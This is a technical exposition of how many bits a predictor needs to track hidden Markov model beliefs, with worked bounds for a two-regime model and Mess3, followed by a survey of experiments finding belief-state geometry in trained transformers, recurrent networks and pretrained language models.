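In the two-regime model, whose hidden regime flips with probability 1/5 after each symbol, each history has a different correct forecast. There are 2,048 histories of length 11, so a predictor that retains 10 bits must give two of them the same forecast and be wrong about at least one. A predictor with more bits fails in the same way on longer histories, so no finite number of bits is enough to predict this process exactly, even though its belief state is a single real number.

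A coin with unknown bias also needs ever more bits, although its family has order 1. For RRXOR, whose 36 belief states spread over four dimensions, 6 bits are enough for exact prediction. Whether a finite state can be exact depends on the number of belief states, not the belief dimension. If it cannot be exact, the relevant measure is how fast its errors shrink as the number of bits grows.

### Rounding the belief after every symbol

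Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, work out how many bits a near-exact predictor needs for hidden Markov models whose probabilities it knows. The predictor starts in a fixed state and computes each new state from the old one and the latest symbol. Its memory is whatever it keeps between symbols, including any stored copy of earlier symbols. The update rule, a clock and temporary calculations do not count as memory.

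One task for such a machine is to answer any question about the future, for example whether a 1 will appear in the next thousand symbols. An answer is accurate to ε if it is within a factor e^ε of the true probability. For ε = 0.1, that means an error of at most about 10% in either direction.

The obvious method is to round the belief after every symbol, so each update starts from a belief that already contains rounding errors, and these could build up. For example, a running count in bfloat16 gets stuck at 256. Errors build up less in beliefs about a changing hidden state, because each update shrinks the errors left by earlier ones.

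To see this, measure the error in a belief by the difference in log odds. A new symbol adds the same amount to the log odds of the true belief and the rounded one, so it leaves their difference unchanged. (Ordinary differences can grow. If a symbol is nine times as likely in one regime as in the other, beliefs of 0.01 and 0.02 in that regime become about 0.08 and 0.16.) The possible flip then pulls both beliefs towards one half. It turns odds x into (1 + 4x)/(4 + x), which multiplies a small difference in log odds by

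15x / ((1 + 4x)(4 + x)).

This factor is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.6. Every update therefore removes at least 40% of the old error.

With more hidden states, the Hilbert metric replaces the difference in log odds. The distance between beliefs u and w is the largest value of log(uᵢ/wᵢ) minus the smallest. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) explains that a transition matrix with only positive entries always brings two different beliefs closer together in this metric, which other distances don't guarantee. The contraction coefficient κ is the largest possible ratio of the new distance to the old. *Sequential Bayesian inference for static parameters in dynamic state space models* (2014) credits Atar and Zeitouni (1997) and Le Gland and Oudjane (2004) with using the metric to prove that filters are stable.

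Each step multiplies the existing error by at most κ, and rounding then adds at most η. If κ is below 1, choosing η = (1 − κ)ε ensures that an error that starts at or below ε stays there forever. The answers are then equally accurate, because the probability of any future event is an average of its probabilities under the different hidden states, weighted by the belief. If every weight is within a factor e^ε of the correct one, so is the average, however rare or distant the event.

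The coefficient κ is below 1 if every hidden state can lead to every hidden state, including itself, in one step. If the hidden state never changes, κ is 1 and old errors need not fade. An unknown parameter is a hidden state that never changes, so the result does not cover the coin with unknown bias or a hidden Markov model with unknown probabilities.

### Five bits for the two-regime model

With ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.6, the permitted rounding error is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. After the first symbol, the odds between the regimes stay between 1/4 and 4, so the log odds lie between −1.386 and 1.386. A grid of 71 evenly spaced values covers this range in steps of just under 0.04. One more label for the initial belief of 0.5 brings the total to 72 states, which fit in 7 bits. Rounding to the nearest grid value moves the log odds by at most half a step, so in this model the errors stay below 0.05, half of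 ε.

Feng and Meng traced every transition from the initial belief and found that the machine can reach only 29 of its 72 states, so 5 bits are enough to store the state. The other states are unreachable because much of the grid lies in the gaps of the fractal, where no belief falls.

At least six states are necessary. For any two of the histories 00000, 00010, 01110, 00001, 11101 and 01011, either the probability that the next two symbols are 00 or the probability that they are 11 differs by a factor of at least 1.222. If two of these histories shared a state, the predictor would give the same answer after both. That answer would have to be within a factor e^0.1 of both true probabilities, so they could differ by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.2214.

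For m hidden states, the construction uses at most

1 + (1 + ⌈2L/η⌉)^(m−1)

states, where L is the logarithm of the largest transition probability divided by the smallest, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The number of bits is therefore about (m − 1) log₂(1/ε) plus a constant. Each halving of the error costs one more bit for each of the m − 1 free coordinates of the belief.

For the Mess3 process with x = 0.05, κ is 17/19 and L is log 18. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives 551 grid values for each of two coordinates, or 303,602 states in all. So 19 bits are enough to answer every question about the process's future to within about 10%, even though its belief states form a fractal. The bound doesn't use the fractal dimension.

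### Why small errors add up

A network that predicts text forecasts each symbol in turn, and training adds up the losses. Over T symbols, the total loss of an approximate predictor is its expected extra cross-entropy compared with the correct forecasts. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution of the T symbols and the distribution the predictor would generate by sampling each symbol from its own forecast and feeding it back in.

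Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi proved that a self-updating summary that forecasts each next symbol exactly also forecasts the whole future exactly. A summary that forecasts each next symbol only approximately may forecast the whole future poorly, because small losses at each step can add up to a large loss over a long run.

Feng and Meng turn this into a lower bound on memory. A machine with K states has at most K next-symbol distributions to choose from at any given time. In the two-regime model, each of these is one number, the probability of a 1. The correct probability varies with the history and has some distribution μ over long histories. The machine must replace it with one of its K numbers, as if rounding to a scale with K marks. Let D_K(μ) be the smallest possible mean squared error of such a rounding, with the K marks in the best places. (For larger alphabets, the error is half the sum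 of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities.)

By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence between two distributions, in nats, is at least twice the square of this error. The machine therefore loses at least 2D_K(μ) per symbol on average. The chain rule for KL divergence says that the loss on a sequence is the sum of the expected losses at its steps. If the total loss must stay within ε whenever the run of T symbols starts, then

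ε ≥ 2T · D_K(μ).

With three states, D₃(μ) is above 0.001227, so the machine loses at least 0.245 nats over 100 symbols. Keeping the loss within 0.1 nats over that length therefore requires at least four states. With ten states, D₁₀(μ) is above 0.0000062, so the machine loses at least 0.124 nats over 10,000 symbols, and keeping the loss within 0.1 nats requires at least eleven states.

This inequality holds for every stationary process with a finite alphabet, provided that the symbols determine the machine's state. It extends a one-step bound from *Provable superior accuracy in machine learned quantum models* (Yang, Garner and colleagues, 2021), which studies memory-limited models and shows that quantum memory can reduce the loss. In one family of processes, exact prediction takes three classical states but only one qubit, so any classical machine with two states has some loss that a one-qubit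 machine can avoid.

### From squared errors to bits

Turning the inequality into a number of bits requires knowing how fast D_K(μ) can fall as K grows. If the correct forecast takes only finitely many values, D_K(μ) reaches zero. Otherwise it is positive for every K, and a predictor with any fixed number of states eventually exceeds a fixed total budget.

For models with two hidden states, Feng and Meng prove that the forecasts cannot cluster too tightly. An interval of length h contains the correct forecast with probability at most a constant times h^d, for some positive d. If K intervals are to contain it at least half the time, their length must therefore be at least of order K^(−1/d). So D_K(μ) is at least of order K^(−2/d), and the machine needs at least

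(d/2) log₂(T/ε)

bits, minus a constant.

In the two-regime model, no symbol has probability above 0.74, so a specific history of ℓ symbols has probability at most 0.74^ℓ. Each further symbol shrinks the distance between the beliefs that different histories lead to by a factor of at most about ten. Together these give d ≈ 0.13. The lower bound on memory then grows by only 0.065 bits for each doubling of T/ε, far less than the known machines use. The true rate depends on how fast D_K(μ) falls, which defines the quantisation dimension of the forecasts. That dimension can differ from the information dimension that Jurgens and Crutchfield use to measure the growth of memory.

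The upper bounds come from rounding the belief more finely. If each forecast has a log error of at most ε/T, the probability of every word of up to T symbols is within a factor e^ε of its true value. With two hidden states, this takes about log₂(T/ε) bits. Meeting a limit on the expected total loss takes half as many bits, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small error and a precision of √(ε/T) is therefore enough.

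Here are the counts for the two-regime model at ε = 0.1, with bits in parentheses:

| Task | Length T | States proved necessary | States that are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer any question about the future | any | 6 (3) | 29 (5) |
| Give every word a probability within a factor e^0.1 | 100 | 6 (3) | 257 (9) |
| Give every word a probability within a factor e^0.1 | 10,000 | 11 (4) | 3,139 (12) |
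| Keep the expected total loss below 0.1 nats | 100 | 4 (2) | 51 (6) |
| Keep the expected total loss below 0.1 nats | 10,000 | 11 (4) | 183 (8) |

These machines need two or three more bits when the sequence is a hundred times longer. Removing the unreachable values from a grid of 458,825 leaves the 3,139 states.

The constructions work for any finite number of hidden states, as long as all transition probabilities are positive. Feng and Meng prove that log(1/ε) bits for questions and log(T/ε) bits for long runs are the best possible orders, but their proof covers only two hidden states, with all transition and emission probabilities positive. With more hidden states, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol forecast, so a spread-out set of beliefs may not give spread-out forecasts. The 19 bits for Mess3 are so far an upper bound without a matching lower bound.

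They also apply the inequality to a recurrent network that learns to imitate a language model. A network with b bits of retained state can produce at most 2^b different next-token distributions at each step. Suppose that replacing the language model's forecasts with K fixed distributions gives a squared error of at least cK^(−2/d), averaged over the T steps. Then the imitator needs at least (d/2) log₂(2cT/ε) bits. How large d is for a real language model remains an empirical question.

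### When the length stops mattering

The memory needed depends on T partly because the total loss is held fixed as the sequence gets longer. Language models are usually compared by perplexity, which depends on the average loss per token. If the allowed loss is a nats per symbol, the total allowed loss is aT, and the inequality becomes a ≥ 2D_K(μ). T cancels, and the memory needed is of order log(1/a) bits.

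For example, a total loss of 0.1 nats over 100 symbols allows 0.001 nats per symbol. The machine with 51 states stays within this limit at every step, whatever the history, so the same 6 bits also keep the average loss below 0.001 nats over a million symbols.

Even cruder machines do well by this measure. In simulations, Feng and Meng rounded the belief to a grid of 17 values, but the machine can reach only nine of them, so 4 bits can store its state. Its estimated total loss over 4,096 symbols was 1.71 nats, or about 0.0006 bits per symbol. The process has an entropy rate of 0.883 bits per symbol, so an exact predictor would do only slightly better.

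But the average can be small even when errors on rare sequences are large. From one starting belief, the same machine's probability for a run of 16,384 ones is off by a factor of about e^356. Adding two well-chosen values to the grid reduces this error to about 2%, but the expected total loss still grows in proportion to T.

A machine that only has to generate a realistic continuation can also use private randomness to avoid the dependence on T. It draws a regime at random, using the probabilities in its rounded belief, and then simulates the hidden Markov model. It stores the regime, emits a symbol, flips the regime with probability 1/5, and repeats. Because the rounding error enters only once, the machine generates words of any length with a probability within a factor e^0.1 of the true one. This takes 29 states for observing and two for simulating, which still fit into 5 bits.

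The lower bound does not apply here because the visible symbols no longer determine the machine's state. The simulated regime is still random given the symbols so far. Averaging over it can give a different next-symbol distribution after every history, even though the regime has only two values.

Private simulation does not help a predictor that must assign a probability to each symbol as it arrives from outside. Such a predictor must return to its rounded belief at every step, and its losses add up. Feng and Meng leave open whether randomness in the update itself could save memory.

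### Dividing the beliefs into boxes

An earlier paper, *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017), connects memory with fractal dimension more directly. It divides the space of beliefs into boxes of side s and keeps only the label of the box that contains the current belief. This takes about s^(−D) labels, where D is the box-counting dimension.

They measure the loss by how much more the history reveals about the entire future than the label does. They argue that this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to s, or faster, so reducing it to δ takes at most about δ^(−D) boxes. For Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.6, they estimate D at about 1.9, so cutting the loss tenfold takes at most about 80 times as many boxes.

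A predictor could instead remember the last L symbols. The number of possible words of length L also grows like a power of 1/δ, but the power can be arbitrarily large if old symbols stay informative for a long time. The difference is greatest when there are only finitely many belief states, as in the Even process. Small enough boxes separate all of its belief states and the loss drops to zero, while the number of words keeps growing with L.

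These are only upper bounds, and Marzen and Crutchfield give a plausibility argument for the step from finite to infinite futures. If all transition probabilities are positive, we can prove this step with the weighted averages used above and get a better rate. Two beliefs in the same small box assign nearly the same probability to every future event, and the ratio of the two probabilities differs from 1 by an amount of order s. KL divergence is quadratic in such differences, so the loss shrinks at least as fast as s², and about δ^(−D/2) boxes are enough.

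The current box label and the next symbol may not determine the next label, because two beliefs in the same box can move to different boxes after the same symbol. In Feng and Meng's machines, the rounded belief and the next symbol always determine the next rounded belief. For hidden Markov models with positive transitions, contraction lets a machine meet this requirement with few extra bits.

### When updating a summary costs more than storing it

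For other processes, a near-exact predictor needs many bits. In one such process, a stream begins with n fair coin tosses, and each later bit copies the one n places earlier, with some chance of an error. The number of 1s among the last n bits determines the probability that the next n bits will all be 1s. For n = 512, this count fits in 10 bits.

A predictor that stores only the count cannot keep it up to date. When a new bit arrives, the oldest bit leaves the window, and the predictor needs to know whether to subtract a 1. Feng and Meng show that keeping an estimate of the count with mean squared error E² takes on the order of

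n/(1 + E²) + log₂ n

bits, as long as E² is at most a fixed fraction of n that is below one quarter. (Always guessing n/2 has a mean squared error of n/4 and needs no memory.)

The first term is needed because the state must contain roughly how many 1s each block of old bits had. If we feed the machine n more bits, its estimate changes as each old block leaves the window. Since we know the new bits, we can work out from these changes roughly how many 1s each old block had. The state must have held that information before the new bits arrived.

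For n = 512 and a typical error of 2.5, one of their methods uses 47 bits to store a count for each of the last six complete 99-bit blocks and for the current block. If the error must stay below 2.5 after every possible history, any method needs at least 102 bits. Storing all 512 bits of the window is enough to maintain an exact count. The memory needed to keep a count up to date can therefore be much larger than the count itself.

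### Capacity and usable precision

A network activation with 64 values at 16 bits each holds 1,024 bits. The machines for the two-regime model need between 5 and 12 bits, and the one for Mess3 needs 19. If the activation were the entire retained state and every bit were usable, it could store the two-regime model's belief precisely enough to meet the word-by-word guarantee at ε = 0.1 for sequences of more than 10^300 symbols.

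A single bfloat16 value would be enough to answer questions about that model's future. Storing log odds of up to 1.386 in its 8 significant bits causes a rounding error of at most about 0.004. If the update itself is accurate, contraction limits the accumulated error to 0.004/0.4, or about 0.01. Every answer is then correct to within about 1%.

But a network may not be able to use all 1,024 bits in the format. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) defines capacity as the logarithm of the number of codewords that can be told apart. If noise left only four distinguishable levels in each value, 64 values would hold 128 bits. If, in addition, only ten of the values could vary independently, they would hold 20 bits, barely enough for the Mess3 machine. The paper adds that usable information depends on how well one part of the system writes the code and another reads it.

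A vector's usable capacity can be far below its nominal capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. Each input vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 16-bit values, or 32,768 bits, which is nominally enough for 1,931 arbitrary tokens. The model could reproduce up to 512 tokens from books, though it would have predicted some of them without the vector. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 2,100 bits, or 6.5% of the nominal capacity.

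The usable share depends on both the network and the format. With vectors of the same width, the older model Pythia-1.4B gained only about 800 bits. Finding a vector that encodes a text is also harder than decoding it. Kuratov and colleagues searched for the best vector separately for each text, while networks trained to compress text directly usually compress it losslessly by no more than about tenfold.

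If a 64-value activation could also use 6.5% of its bits, it would have about 66 usable bits, still more than three times what the Mess3 machine needs. This estimate is rough because an input vector tuned to one text may not be representative of the activations that a small network computes.

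## What transformers and recurrent networks store

A recurrent network carries only its activation vector from one symbol to the next, so the vector's width limits its memory. A transformer also keeps a record of every earlier token, so it has a different kind of limit. Experiments on small trained networks show how much space belief states take up in an activation vector.

### A fixed state and a growing cache

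A recurrent network computes its new state h′ = F(h, x) from the old state h and the latest symbol x. The state has the same number of values no matter how many symbols the network has read. The network can't recover anything about the past that F leaves out of the state, so an exact recurrent predictor must keep everything it needs to predict all future symbols, not just the next one.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the text. Each layer adds to this vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each attention head computes a key and a value, both short vectors, from the activations at every position, and a query from those at the current position. The head outputs a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys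 better match the query. The network caches the keys and values because later tokens will need them too.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues found a fractal in a small transformer with four layers. Each layer has one head whose keys and values have 8 entries each, so each token adds 4 × 16 = 64 numbers to the cache. The network's width is also 64. After ten tokens, the cache holds 640 numbers, although no activation vector has grown.

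The tokens determine the cache, so it contains no more information than the text. But the complete text is always a sufficient statistic. An exact predictor must hold a sufficient statistic, and a transformer does so without compressing anything, at least until the text exceeds its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in.

The final vector at each position has to determine only the next-token probabilities, which for an alphabet of k symbols are k − 1 free numbers. A recurrent state must also preserve distinctions that matter only later, which a transformer can keep in its cache. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that the final vector is a sufficient summary of the past if it gives the correct next-token probabilities and, together with the next token, determines the next final vector. Wieck-Sosa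 and Shalizi used the second condition, the update condition, for predictive states. A recurrent network satisfies it by construction, but ordinary training does not force a transformer to.

Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The rest of a route depends only on the current intersection and the destination. The ordinary transformer's top prediction was always a legal turn, but when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, it continued them identically only 65% of the time. Its final vectors also used far more dimensions than the task required. Their effective rank, which measures how many directions they spread over, was about 160. Adding a training penalty for final vectors that are hard to predict from the previous one and the new token reduced the rank to about 53 and raised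 the share of identical continuations to 71%.

### A fixed number of layers

A recurrent network reads n symbols by applying its update n times, one after another. A transformer processes all n positions in parallel, with only one round of attention per layer to pass information between them. Belief updating looks unsuited to a transformer because each belief depends on the one before.

For a hidden Markov model, the belief after n symbols is the starting belief times the product of n matrices, rescaled. The matrices can be grouped in any way, so the product can be computed in parallel. Multiplying neighbouring pairs at the same time, then neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on, takes 10 rounds for 1,024 symbols and 20 for about a million. If one layer could do one round, the number of layers this method needs for an exact belief would grow with the logarithm of the sequence length,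 and any fixed number would be too few for long enough sequences.

A near-exact belief can be computed in a fixed number of rounds if old symbols lose their influence. In the Mess3 process with x = 0.05, suppose a predictor starts from equal probabilities and uses only the last 32 symbols. By the contraction argument for rounded beliefs, each of its probabilities is within a factor e^0.1 of the correct one, whatever the earlier symbols were. Multiplying the 32 matrices in pairs takes five rounds. This does not show that trained transformers multiply matrices this way, and the one-layer networks described below use a cruder method.

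### The fractal in a trained transformer

Shai and colleagues trained their transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3, with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85 and a context of ten symbols. The training data did not include the hidden states. After training, they fed the network every possible input, and for each one they recorded the vector a of 64 activations at the end of the last layer and calculated the correct belief b. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and the vector c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b. The fitted points lay in a two-dimensional subspace and formed a recognisable copy of the Mess3 fractal.

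Regression from 64 dimensions can produce patterns by chance, so they ran several controls. Fitting the map on 20% of the data and testing it on the other 80% hardly changed the error. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the prediction loss fell.

These controls make a coincidence unlikely, but they don't show that the network stores more than its next forecast. In Mess3 with these settings, the probability that the next symbol is *a* is

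0.114 + 0.659 · η₁,

where η₁ is the probability of the first hidden state. The same formula holds for the other two symbols. The correct forecasts therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and any network that predicts Mess3 well must produce that copy at its output.

The RRXOR process separates the two possibilities, because many of its 36 belief states share a next-symbol forecast. The regression found no faithful image of the 36 beliefs in any single layer, but it found one when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all the layers. Distances between beliefs in this image agreed closely with distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) and poorly with distances between the next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). So the network keeps distinctions that matter only for later symbols, but spreads them over several layers. The width of one layer is therefore not the limit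 on the belief that the network can hold at a position.

The beliefs need not appear in linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also report that Keenan Pepper found the belief geometry of the same processes in recurrent networks.

The fit to Mess3 has limited resolution. Its mean squared error was 0.0004, so the typical error in a probability was about 0.02. After the inputs *aaaa* and *baaa*, the correct probabilities of the first hidden state are 0.989 and 0.984. That difference is about a quarter of the typical error, so we cannot tell from the regression whether the network represents it accurately. A context of ten symbols also allows only 88,572 different inputs, so the experiment compared a finite set of points with a finite stage of the fractal. Even at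 that stage, much of the detail is smaller than the error.

### How attention adds up the evidence

A single attention layer cannot update a belief one symbol at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with many settings of x and α and examined the activations between the attention and feed-forward steps. These activations also formed a fractal, but with a different shape from the fractal of correct beliefs.

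Its shape follows from what one round of attention can do. In the first layer, the value at a position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. If the weights depend only on distance, the output is a sum with one term per token. The natural sum of this kind starts from the belief before any data, π, and adds the change that each token would cause if it were the only one observed:

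r = π + Σ [P(current state | token s) − π].

For Mess3, π gives each state probability 1/3. A single *a* changes the belief by δ = (α − 1/3, β − 1/3, β − 1/3), where β = (1 − α)/2, and the other symbols do the same for their own states. At each later step, the hidden state may move. This turns a probability p into (1 − 3x)p + x, so it multiplies any departure from 1/3 by 1 − 3x. A token n places back therefore contributes (1 − 3x)ⁿδ, and the constrained belief is

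r = π + Σ (1 − 3x)ⁿ δ(token n places back).

After one symbol, this sum equals the Bayesian belief. With more symbols, it is a first-order approximation, which is good when each symbol carries little evidence. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the sum gives the first state a probability of 0.747 after *aa*, and the correct value is 0.735. After *bbba*, it gives 0.464 for the first state and 0.472 for the second, while the correct values are 0.441 and 0.412, so the sum puts the two states in the wrong order. For x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, where each symbol carries more evidence, the sum after *aa* is 1.29, which is too large to be a probability.

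The errors arise because Bayesian updating multiplies the odds by each symbol's likelihood ratio, while accounting for a possible change of state pulls the probabilities toward their long-run values. A single weighted sum of probabilities cannot reproduce both operations.

The trained networks matched the formula in detail. For x = 0.15, attention weights fell by a factor of about 1 − 3x = 0.55 with each step back and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The values formed three clusters, one per symbol, pointing to the corners of a triangle. Agreement was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and weakened gradually outside that range. At the first two positions, the token's own starting vector pointed opposite to the predicted direction, which remains unexplained.

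The formula also implies that one head is too few when x is above 1/3. In that range 1 − 3x is negative, so the evidence from a token changes sign with every step. A single head cannot reproduce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks predicted worse in this range and represented the beliefs incompletely. Two-head networks used values pointing in opposite directions, one set for even distances and one for odd, and came close to the correct forecasts. The limit does not come from width, which was 64 in both cases.

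The feed-forward step then turns the intermediate fractal into something close to the correct one by stretching some regions and compressing others. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this map. The belief dimension is 2, but the activations do not lie exactly in a plane. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the two directions with the most variation accounted for 77% of the variance at the end of the network, and the top three accounted for 98%.

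### How many dimensions the networks use

Shai and colleagues inferred from their 2024 results that a transformer with the lowest possible loss needs at least as many dimensions as the smallest model of its data has hidden states. They added that, for natural language, this number would exceed any network's width, so a language model would have to store beliefs in compressed form. Later experiments show one way to compress beliefs without loss.

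In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the combined output of five independent processes. The joint belief about these processes varies in 242 dimensions, but ten numbers are enough to specify it. Each of the 432 combinations of outputs appeared as a single arbitrary token, so the token labels did not reveal the five separate outputs.

Before training, about 100 directions were needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations of a network of width 120. After training, 11 were enough. The joint representation would have needed 135, more than the width allows. But networks of width 480, which had room for all 242 dimensions of the joint representation, also ended up near 11. The five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces of about two dimensions each. Even the starting vectors for the 432 tokens varied mainly along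 about 12 directions, the number needed to record the five separate outputs.

Keeping the parts separate is exact as long as each token updates each part independently. Shai and colleagues found the same arrangement when the five processes formed a chain, with each one's behaviour depending on the outputs of those before it. Separate parts lose accuracy when a token leaves them correlated. Suppose two hidden switches are each on with probability 0.5, and a genuine report that both are on would raise each probability to 0.9. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the report is random noise, each switch is on with probability 0.7. But both are on with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53, whereas independence would give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the two separate probabilities no longer fully describe the belief.

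To create this situation, Shai and colleagues replaced each token, with probability ε, by a random one. For every ε, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this made their forecasts less accurate. The representations stayed that size when ε was small, but when it was larger they slowly spread into more dimensions and the forecasts improved. A trained network can therefore be inexact because training favoured a simpler representation, even when the network is wide enough for a better one.

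Recurrent networks partly followed the same pattern. In narrow ones, about ten directions again accounted for 95% of the variance. In wider ones, the variance spread over more directions but remained closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this to processes that influence each other in a loop. Each agent is a small hidden Markov model whose probabilities depend on the symbol it has just received, and its output becomes another agent's input. They prove that an observer who sees all the symbols, and whose initial beliefs about the agents are independent, can track each agent separately forever. In one experiment, N agents passed symbols around a ring. Separate beliefs about these agents take up to 8N dimensions, while a joint belief takes 9^N − 1. For five agents, that is at most 40 dimensions instead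 of 59,048.

The trained networks had a width of 120. For three, four and five agents, the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variance was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions. For three agents, varying the width from 60 to 240 made little difference, which suggests that the process, not the width, determines how many dimensions a network uses.

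Hiding some of the symbols can increase the number of dimensions needed to represent the belief. In another experiment, an observer who saw both agents' outputs needed 8 dimensions, and one who saw only one agent's outputs needed about 22. The second observer has to average over the missing symbols, and an average of independent beliefs is generally not independent, as with the two switches. The transformers also needed more dimensions when they saw only one agent's outputs, 27 on average compared with 16 when they saw both, though both numbers were higher than the theory predicts.

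All these counts depend on the 95% threshold. A direction with little variance can encode a distinction that matters for a later forecast. Ehrlich and colleagues also note that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The counts describe most of the variation in the activations, so they are not lower limits on what exact prediction needs.

### What a linear fit can show

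Ehrlich and colleagues also ran their regression on untrained networks. In one setup, it recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. Shuffling the beliefs reduced R² to about zero throughout, so that control would not have revealed the high scores without training. The constrained update suggests an explanation. A belief is often close to a weighted sum of contributions from recent tokens, and activations retain some information about those tokens even when the weights are random, so the regression can compute much of the sum itself.

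Changing the activations is a stronger test. Ehrlich and colleagues took the part of the last layer's activations that encoded the belief about one agent and replaced it with the corresponding part for a different history. The network's forecast moved about 98% of the way to the correct forecast for the altered belief. In some other processes, the same kind of change had much less effect.

Low prediction loss is also limited evidence that a network predicts exactly. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several small processes, including the Even process, and found that the loss at each position approached the exact theoretical minimum. Most of the networks that Ehrlich and colleagues trained came within a few thousandths of a nat of their theoretical minimum, but the estimate of that minimum was uncertain by about 0.001 nats. The nine-state machine for the two-regime model does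 only about 0.0004 nats per symbol worse than an exact predictor, so a measurement this coarse could not distinguish the two.

Each network so far learned from a single artificial source for which the researchers could calculate the correct beliefs, and most saw only eight to ten tokens at a time. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) took six pretrained language models and, without training them further, gave them sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. For this task, a language model must infer the process from the letters as well as track the process's hidden state.

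The forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off short of the optimum. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B became about as accurate as a predictor that knows the process but uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. One of the four was a version of Mess3. A predictor that knows this process needs only two numbers to store its belief, and the network's activation vectors have 4,096, so the network's errors on it can't come from a lack of room for the belief.

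Linear regression recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Again, part of this reflects the method. Balcells and colleagues also tried letters drawn independently at random. For three of the four kinds of process, regression was still surprisingly good at recovering the beliefs those letters would have implied, though letters from the real process gave better results in most cases. They also replaced the encoded belief at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the forecasts moved to those of the new belief, while random beliefs had no such effect. It remains unresolved whether the information beyond the next-letter forecast affects later forecasts.

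Context length also affects such tests. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the fits behave differently for sequences of only four symbols, which produce too few distinct beliefs.

Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for natural text, so researchers search for shapes that look like them. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex, and found 13 candidates. Features can form such a shape without encoding a belief, so Levinson also tested whether positions inside the shape help to predict the text, and whether changing them alters the model's output. Both tests supported only one candidate, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.
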